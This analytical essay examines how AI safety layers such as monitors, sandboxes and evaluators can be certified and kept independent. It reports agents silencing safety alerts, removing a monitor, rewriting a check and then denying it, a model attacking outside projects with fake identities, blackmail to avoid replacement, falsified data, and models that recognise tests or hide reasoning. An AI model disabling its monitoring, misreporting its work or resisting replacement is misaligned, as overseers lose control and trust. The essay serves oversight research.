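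Leveson also objects to safety cases themselves, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. An extreme example is the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's British inquiry found in 2009 that BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case on the assumption that it was safe anyway, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading it properly, so its review added nothing, which is a warning about the third premise as well.

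### Safety cases at AI developers

Buhl, Sett and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI brought safety cases to a wide audience in the field with *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends them for both company policy and regulation. In the same year, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it would undermine their monitoring.

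OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 is more concrete. It covers reinforcement learning and groups the technical safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express lists many of the measures. For alignment, OpenAI would clean its training data with AI agents and manual review, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and block further progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. For containment, it would have versions of the model taken from the training run attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. For monitoring, it would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and urgent alerts would page someone and automatically pause the run.

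Some of these measures protect one layer from another. For example, OpenAI would not let the software that grades a model see the model's written reasoning. If the grader could see it, training might reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitor would lose its best evidence. The monitoring certificate should state assumptions such as the grader not seeing the reasoning, and the alignment team should have to guarantee them.

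The proposal also requires a research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist to approve a run, and asks for written dissents describing how it could go wrong. The dissents partly address Leveson's worry. But all three approvers work for OpenAI, and thezvi doubts that the whole list, if carried out, would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. That seems right even for current models, because listing good measures does not show why they are enough together. In November OpenAI wrote that it judges at each stage whether the "combined protections are sufficient", which is the right question, but it has not published an argument that they are.

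Feakins and colleagues (2026) think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that the argument in AI safety cases is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Cases like this can become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that only confirm what the company had already decided.

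OpenAI's proposal avoids part of this criticism because it begins during training, but it stops before deployment. Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the argument into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection applies to certifying layers separately. Their alternative is a single diagram that starts from the goal of avoiding catastrophe and breaks it down into two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Each hazard has controls for development, deployment and after deployment. Each branch still ends in separate evidence about a particular control, and somebody has to assess that evidence. A certificate could provide that assessment within their diagram, as long as the certificates aren't treated as a substitute for the overall argument.

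OpenAI's plans for outside assessment allow for both tasks. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the assessment of safety cases and of critical safeguards as separate categories. Apollo Research's assignment shows why the two must meet. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out four claims that Apollo will test:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer;
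- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

We can trust the claim that no model has attempted subversion only as far as we can trust that someone would have noticed an attempt. If the main evidence that monitors work were that they had found no attempts, the reasoning would be circular. Apollo can avoid this by staging attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

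### Would certificates make people rely on layers more?

Certifying a layer is meant to let other people rely on it, but they may rely on it too much. The American retailer Target said it had been certified in September 2013 as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. Before the end of that year, thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it, and staff had not acted on alerts from the company's monitoring tool. Nobody has shown that the certificate made the staff complacent, but it did not establish that they would act on alerts.

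Relying more on an improved layer can cancel the benefit of the improvement, as it did for the invented company that added a second judge and then gave its agents five times as much work. Suppose a certifier finds a weakness in a monitor, and the repair cuts the share of escapes it misses from 20% to 5%. If the sandbox team reads the certificate and postpones its own repairs, and escapes then increase more than fourfold, the monitor will miss more escapes than it did before.

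Refusing to issue certificates would not stop teams from relying on one another, because they already do so without them. In July, OpenAI relied on its sandbox for nearly everything, even though it had no certificate for the sandbox. A certificate at least sets a limit on that reliance that someone can enforce.

Chemical plants cap the credit they give an ordinary control system. They must assume it fails at least about one time in ten, however good its record, unless its builders followed the stricter rules for safety systems. An AI company could apply the same cap to its monitor. The sandbox team would then have to plan as if one escape in ten went unseen, even though the certificate guarantees 92% detection and the test average was 98%. At 100 escapes a year, that means planning for ten unseen escapes, which would make it much harder to justify leaving a known escape route open.

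## Testing one layer on its own and keeping the result valid

A layer's certified miss rate will mislead people if the certifier measured it behind other working layers. Suppose a service has an input filter followed by an output classifier, and it blocks 990 of 1,000 test attacks. The filter stops 985 of the 1,000, so the classifier receives only the other 15 and stops 5.

The service blocked 99% of the 1,000 attacks, but the test gives little information about the classifier. It stopped 5 of the 15 attacks that reached it, and with so small a sample, its true rate on attacks of that kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, at 95% confidence. The classifier was never tested on the 985 attacks that the filter stopped. If the filter broke and the same attacks came again, the classifier might stop all of those 985 or none of them, so the service would block between 5 and 990 of the 1,000.

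Testers who record only the total know even less. The service would also have blocked 990 attacks if the filter had stopped 500 and the classifier 490, but that split would have been evidence that the classifier was a strong backup.

Suppose the testers then treat the filter as failed and send all 1,000 attacks straight to the classifier. If it stops 600, the company knows that losing the filter would raise the number of successful attacks from 10 to 400. The company should keep the original result too, because it shows how many attacks get past both layers when both are working.

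### Finding out which layer did the work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, includes a test that separates two layers. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, in which an agent could easily send data or money without authority. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting. The policy reduced the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

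A business that dropped the policy would lose a lot of protection with Sol but very little with Astra. If OpenAI had tested Astra only with the policy in place, people could easily have credited the policy with Astra's low figure.

Testing a monitor on its own means assuming that alignment has failed. A well-behaved model gives a monitor almost nothing to catch, so OpenAI told its models to misbehave. Each model received an ordinary coding task and a secret one, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights, and had to hide the secret task from the monitors. The testers deleted these instructions from the transcript before a monitor read it. A monitor built for the test, with access to both reasoning and actions, caught almost all successful sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well because Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority rating, the only one that pages the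 security team immediately. If a certificate guarantees that a person will be alerted, those cases should count as misses even if the monitor recorded them.

This test measures how well a model can hide sabotage on request. A model with aims of its own might hide it better or worse.

### Removing a layer without causing the harm

Testers who switch off a layer need to know that the others can prevent harm without it, but that may be what they are trying to find out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that ran without the usual classifiers.

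For layers that only judge, such as classifiers and monitors, a company can often avoid the problem by sending each layer a copy of every event. In the example, the filter would still block its 985 attacks, but the classifier would judge all 1,000. This uses some extra computing power but doesn't reduce protection. It works less well for agents, because once a filter blocks an agent's first step, nobody learns what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that safeguards which block actions reduce what the company can learn about how a model would act without them.

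Testing a sandbox requires something that tries to get out, so copies are no use here. The safest arrangement is probably a second barrier around the sandbox, with only fake servers and fake credentials between the two. The two barriers must not share a service, and someone should check the outer one before each run. The testers also need a way to stop the run without relying on the sandbox.

The UK's AISI removed the danger by simulating everything outside the model. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, while other models generated the simulated results of each command. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. In some cases it created fake identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code.

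This test could not harm anyone, but it was less realistic. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. Even so, a model's belief about whether its targets are real does not reliably protect real systems, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked some that it had mistaken for simulated ones.

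### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, was already common in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

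A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a correlation, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

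Astra's test results are hard to interpret because the model often showed awareness that it might be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 200 times higher, at 36 of 100 runs. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

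A certifier can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that models behave worse in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A model may be careless in a test because it thinks nothing there is real.

Who runs the test may matter too. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research group Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A certifier who counts recognition only when the model states it may therefore miss a growing share of cases.

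Suppose a certifier runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, the model misbehaves in at most 0.3% of runs like these. If the model mentioned being tested in half of the runs, the certifier could discard those and claim at most 0.6% from the other 500. That weaker bound would be tolerable, but it assumes that the model was unaware of the test whenever it didn't mention one. If the model recognised the test every time, the 1,000 runs put no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. A certificate for alignment therefore has to include the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in the test, and no other team can guarantee that.

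Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of layers that involve no machine learning. A network block works the same way in a test as in use, but the AI agents trying to break it may hold back if they recognize the test. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect underperformance. A company that tests its sandbox with its own models should therefore use human attackers as well.

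Tests built from real work should be harder for models to recognise. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models, while another model simulated the results of their commands. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. On tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's better result.

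Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to also sample models' behaviour when the models do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not let auditors anticipate problems. A certifier has reason to use both sampling and staged tests, because sampling real use can show whether the staged tests predicted behaviour correctly, and only staged tests can cover a disaster that has not happened yet.

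### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Astra's release also shows that a monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it. OpenAI reports that monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from the record the model leaves, fell substantially. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol, and sometimes almost none, so it often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs.

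Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning while solving a problem, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When it was told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

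Control of this kind could help a model conceal its plans, but perhaps only to a limited extent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so it may be able to hide only tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion also comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. But in some cases Astra tried to evade the monitor merely because it knew one was there, which Sol had not done.

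The specimen certificate for a monitor included the assumption that agents write out their plans as openly as they did in the test. If a certifier had issued it for agents running on Sol, a company that switched to Astra in September would have made that assumption false without changing the monitor.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because alignment tests showed that it respected restrictions more often than Sol. In effect, the company relied more on alignment as monitoring became weaker. This is reasonable only if the evidence for alignment does not depend on the monitor, but some of it came from the monitor. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, but OpenAI's monitor assigned those flags, partly by reading the models' reasoning. A model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

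Other evidence avoids this problem. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra is therefore probably better behaved than Sol, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how much better.

OpenAI says it will not accept a further fall in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card does not state the limit. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, says the chances are "very high" that within a year this kind of monitoring will no longer be able to do its present job, though this is one commentator's forecast based on a short trend. OpenAI itself expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it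 can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Agents that disabled their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). A researcher had asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from Slack without posting any messages there. The agent at first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working for it warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the second to empty the lists of people who received the alerts, which it did. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was alerted to them.

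The other case involved agents running on Astra. A user wanted one agent to copy part of a system from an existing example. The agent already had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the work to a second agent, it weakened this to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced an automatic test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked, the Astra agent said it had not removed the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October.

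Neither case received OpenAI's top-priority rating, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several agents start new deployments with monitoring turned off. It could still monitor those agents, but not the new deployments.

Astra's earlier test results had given little warning of this, since it weakened security in 0.0% of runs in the office tasks. One case in a great deal of real work is consistent with a very low rate, and OpenAI had cautioned in the system card that a test with no failures does not prove a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. But the case occurred within weeks, so it would have been a mistake to treat the zero as a guarantee about monitoring.

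OpenAI does not yet know whether its models tend to evade monitoring specifically or fail to understand why it matters. It plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work and to shut down any work that falls short. It has also told Auto-Review, the model that checks risky operations, to block attempts to disable monitoring. But Auto-Review might accept the agents' justification for doing so, so denying agents permission to edit the monitor's settings would be more dependable.

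### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to the conditions in which the certifier tested the layer, and developers keep changing those conditions. Even a small change to a prompt can invalidate it. When AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra's attacks on outside projects fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, so a product team that shortened such a prompt could undo most of the benefit. New products also change the conditions. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had amended its system card to cover two related models and a line of always-on agents. Attackers can also invalidate a certificate by inventing a new method.

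A company could give certificates a fixed term, renew them whenever something changes, or check continuously that the layer is running, but each of these approaches would miss something.

| Event | 90-day term | Recertification on change | Daily check that the layer is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model whose reasoning is harder to monitor | Found at renewal | Found before use | Missed |
| Agent empties the list of people to alert | Found at renewal | Missed if nobody reports the change | Missed if it checks only the monitor |
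| Attackers invent a new method | Found at renewal, if the testers know of it | Missed | Missed |

A fixed term covers the most kinds of event but can leave people relying on a worthless certificate for months. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and someone tests the safeguard at intervals of T, safety engineers estimate that it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time, because failures happen on average halfway between tests. With one hidden failure a year and a test every 90 days, a monitor would be out of action for about 45 days, or 12% of the year. If it missed 2% of dangerous events while working, it would miss about 14% over the whole year. A daily check would cut the time lost to about half a day.

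Recertification on change would find most problems with a new model before anyone relied on the old result, but only if somebody recognises the change and admits that it matters. A team about to release a product has a reason to call a change minor, since it would otherwise have to repeat hundreds of tests. Repeating only the tests that a change seems likely to affect would take less work but could miss unexpected effects, as Astra shows. OpenAI was still investigating why the model had gained so much control over its reasoning, and was fairly confident that the most obvious cause, direct training on that reasoning, was not responsible. A new model should therefore require the full set of tests.

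Continuous checks are quick and use few resources, but a layer can keep running without protecting anyone, as the monitor did in the Slack case. A better check would send a staged dangerous event through the monitor every day and confirm that a person received the alert. The agents must also be unable to alter this check, because the Astra agents had rewritten the automatic test that was supposed to protect monitoring.

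Continuous sampling can also measure part of a layer's effectiveness. OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors pass. If the reviewer began to find more problems in that sample, the company would have a good reason to suspend the detectors' certificate early.

For a monitor, it is probably most practical to stage an alert every day, fully recertify for every new model, and limit each certificate to 90 days to catch changes that nobody reported. The company should also suspend the certificate as soon as someone publishes an attack that the original tests did not cover, because waiting for renewal would give attackers up to three months to use it.

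## Who can certify, and what makes them independent

A certifier who stages alerts every day and retests every new model has to work closely with the developer, which makes it harder to stay independent. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three kinds:

- technical: the checkers did not build the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools where they can;
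- managerial: a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and can report its findings without the builders' approval;
- financial: the builders do not control the budget, so they cannot stop an unwelcome inquiry by cutting off its money.

A certifier can mislead people if its methods, the scope of its tests or its finances are not independent, even when the other two are. Suppose a company hires someone to certify its monitor. If the certifier writes its staged attacks with the same model that the monitor runs on, it may share the monitor's blind spots. If the company asks only about network escapes, the certifier will not discover that the monitor is much worse at noticing harm spread over many small steps. If the contract comes up for renewal a week after the report, the certifier may resolve its doubts in the company's favour.

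### Five possible certifiers

At least five kinds of organisation could certify an AI safety layer. This table applies the three tests to each.

| Certifier | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Yes, if it did not build the layer | No | No |
| Paid evaluation partner | Usually | Weak, because the client sets the scope | No |
| Embedded nonprofit, such as METR at Anthropic | Mostly, but it uses the company's tools and records | Partial, because the company can redact | Mostly |
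| Licensed private verifier | Yes, if the licence demands it | Yes, if the law sets the scope | Only if the developer does not choose and pay |
| Government institute | Yes | Yes, but often with voluntary access | Yes |

An internal team can see every layer and usually knows the system better than any outsider. But the company's executives set the team's budget and can overrule it, as OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's governance framework provides for advice from outside experts when the company accepts a model's remaining risks, but only "as available and appropriate".

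A paid partner brings its own staff and methods, but it loses technical independence if it also builds what it checks. Irregular, for example, could not independently certify a sandbox that it had set up. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is the clearest example of a lack of financial independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but because of the joint business group, it would not be financially independent even if someone else paid for the assessment.

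METR does better because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company could still pressure METR by withdrawing that access. IEEE 1012 has a category for checkers who work alongside the builders to give them quick feedback, and accepts that this can weaken technical independence.

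Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK's AISI, so developers cannot threaten their budgets. But AISI has depended largely on developers' cooperation, and the British government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that aim to bring the companies' technology into public services. Ministers therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The IEEE tests do not account for this because they cover only independence from the builder.

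### Choosing the certifier

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts consider a threat to the reviewers' independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This choice matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a monitor is inadequate and a competent certifier has a 90% chance of noticing. With one certifier, the developer has a 10% chance of getting an undeserved certificate. If it can approach three and publish only the result it likes, the chance rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), assuming the certifiers err independently. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission, including abandoned ones, would remove most of this advantage.

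Developers also have few certifiers to choose from. A developer with seven layers and 90-day certificates would need about 28 certificates a year, even if it never changed a model. A team of six that did nothing else would have about 13 days for each. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Certifying a full set of layers would therefore require specialists in model training, network security, incident response and several other fields, whom developers also want to hire.

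Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Accountants can follow a stricter rule because there are many of them. Banning everyone with friends or former colleagues at a developer might leave nobody able to judge its training methods, so a more practical rule would exclude particular people from particular assessments.

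Some people also move from outside evaluators to AI developers. In 2025 Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak of AISI led a well-known paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, and both later joined OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed them and a third employee in October 2026 for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni and Korbak believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals will make it harder for assessors to learn what staff know, whatever OpenAI's reason for dismissing the three.

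### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Their companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was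 justified.

CNA describes three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in that position lacks managerial independence even if it has excellent scientists and its own money.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, since bank examiners have legal powers that don't depend on the bank's consent. But METR can still be useful without those powers if it can contradict the company in public, as it did in November.

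On 5 November METR published two reports based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its AI development was speeding up. A reviewer who needed the company's approval to publish might not have been able to report either disagreement.

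Readers cannot easily check METR's reasons, however. According to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He added that this review had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The review is therefore evidence of how Anthropic uses its right to redact, but not yet a test of the new arrangement.

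A certificate for a safety layer should need fewer redactions, because other teams can use a miss rate without knowing how the layer works. But some details would be dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from the specimen certificate which kind of attempt the monitor misses most. The certifier could give the full certificate to the government and every team that relies on the layer, and publish a shorter one with the overall guarantee and a note of what was left out.

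### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give its four assessors more limited access. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security, practical or intellectual property reasons, but not just because the information is unflattering.

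Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of the four assessors may really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

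The rule on publishing what employees say may matter more. Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This restriction is tolerable for a classifier, which Apollo can test itself, but serious for the human layer, because the reasons people give for ignoring an alert may not be written down anywhere. The most important unanswered question about the Hugging Face attack is why staff let the agents continue on 27 June. An assessor trying to answer it would depend on OpenAI to confirm what its employees said.

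Among the other agreements, METR's lets it set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which gives it considerable managerial independence, although OpenAI chose the run. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but thezvi thinks its assignment looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise, and the published terms make that conclusion hard to dispute.

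Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is ordinary practice for security flaws, which attackers could exploit if they were published unfixed. The final report should still give the layer's miss rate before and after the fix. Otherwise readers wouldn't learn that the layer's builders had wrongly believed it was good before the fix.

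### What an assessor can see

Chiodo told Krywko that what auditors need most is access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He and the law professor Lilian Edwards also warn that auditors who share an office with the staff will come to see things as the staff do. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. Auditors have to meet the on-call staff to certify how they respond to alerts, but may find it awkward to fail people they have lunch with every day. One answer is for embedded assessors to gather the evidence and for colleagues who have never worked at the company to decide whether to issue the certificate.

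The evidence a certifier needs may not exist. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar. She found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. August asks every organisation for its records of such near misses, and most have none. Without them, a certifier who arrives after a fault cannot tell whether it had happened before.

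An assessor who examines one part of a system can also miss the failure that matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover every use of the model or how the company responds when something goes wrong. The same problem can arise inside a developer. The monitor in the specimen certificate works only if agents cannot alter its logs. To check this, its assessor needs to see the sandbox or another certifier's evidence about it, but a contract that covers only the monitor may give no right to either. Every certifier should therefore be able to inspect the evidence for the assumptions it records, even when those assumptions concern another team's layer.

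Independence is also of limited use if the developer has made no definite claim to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She has first-hand experience of the difficulty as one of the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. Her objection is strongest for alignment training. It applies less to sandboxing, where a team can already claim that "no process in this environment can open a connection to an outside address", and a certifier can try to refute it.

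### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the government decides what results it wants and requires AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. These firms compete to find the best methods of achieving those results. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation does not hold companies to account. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a similar plan under the name of independent verification organisations.

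Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes the Fathom plan, under which the government sets standards for outcomes, then licenses organisations to verify them. Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do must get a certificate from a licensed organisation, and in return they receive partial protection from certain lawsuits. An organisation that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulators penalise their clients, which the Fathom plan does not, according to Scholl.

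Licensing is attractive for safety layers because a licence could require verifiers to meet all three kinds of independence and use a common form of certificate. Verifiers might also invest in better tests if they could sell them to several developers. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, argues that the arrangement would separate factual questions about safety from the political choice of what risk to accept. Scholl is sceptical, pointing out that good evidence for vaccines has not kept them out of politics.

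### The credit rating agencies

Scholl's main objection comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. A strict agency could lose business immediately, while any penalty for leniency would come years later and be too small to put the agency out of business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were eventually downgraded.

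Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would prefer a product whose verifier required very little, since they would get more features and other people would bear much of the risk. People who buy a building, by contrast, want it to have met a strict fire code, because they would suffer in a fire. If Scholl is right, the AI market could be worse in this respect, because a lax verifier might lose no reputation among the customers who matter most to its clients.

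Proponents reply that the government would license verifiers and judge them by results, so a verifier that approved dangerous systems could lose its whole business. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, shows how this might look in law. It would have let the attorney general withdraw a private certifier's designation if the certifier's independence from the industry was compromised, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The rating agencies faced weaker oversight. The US Congress passed a law in 2006 to register and supervise them, but it expressly barred the regulator from controlling the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The agencies' record is therefore stronger evidence against letting clients shop for a private judgement that nobody checks than against using verifiers that a government actually supervises.

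But judging verifiers by results is difficult when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 0.5% chance of a serious failure every year, and a lax verifier's clients each have a 2% chance. If each verifier has ten clients, the lax one has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in five years (0.98⁵⁰), while the careful one has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. A government that waited for accidents could therefore punish the wrong firm. To avoid this, it would have to retest a sample of certified layers itself, which takes much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Retesting a few layers is less work than certifying all of them, so the plan could work, but only with a well-staffed supervisor.

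### What the rules require

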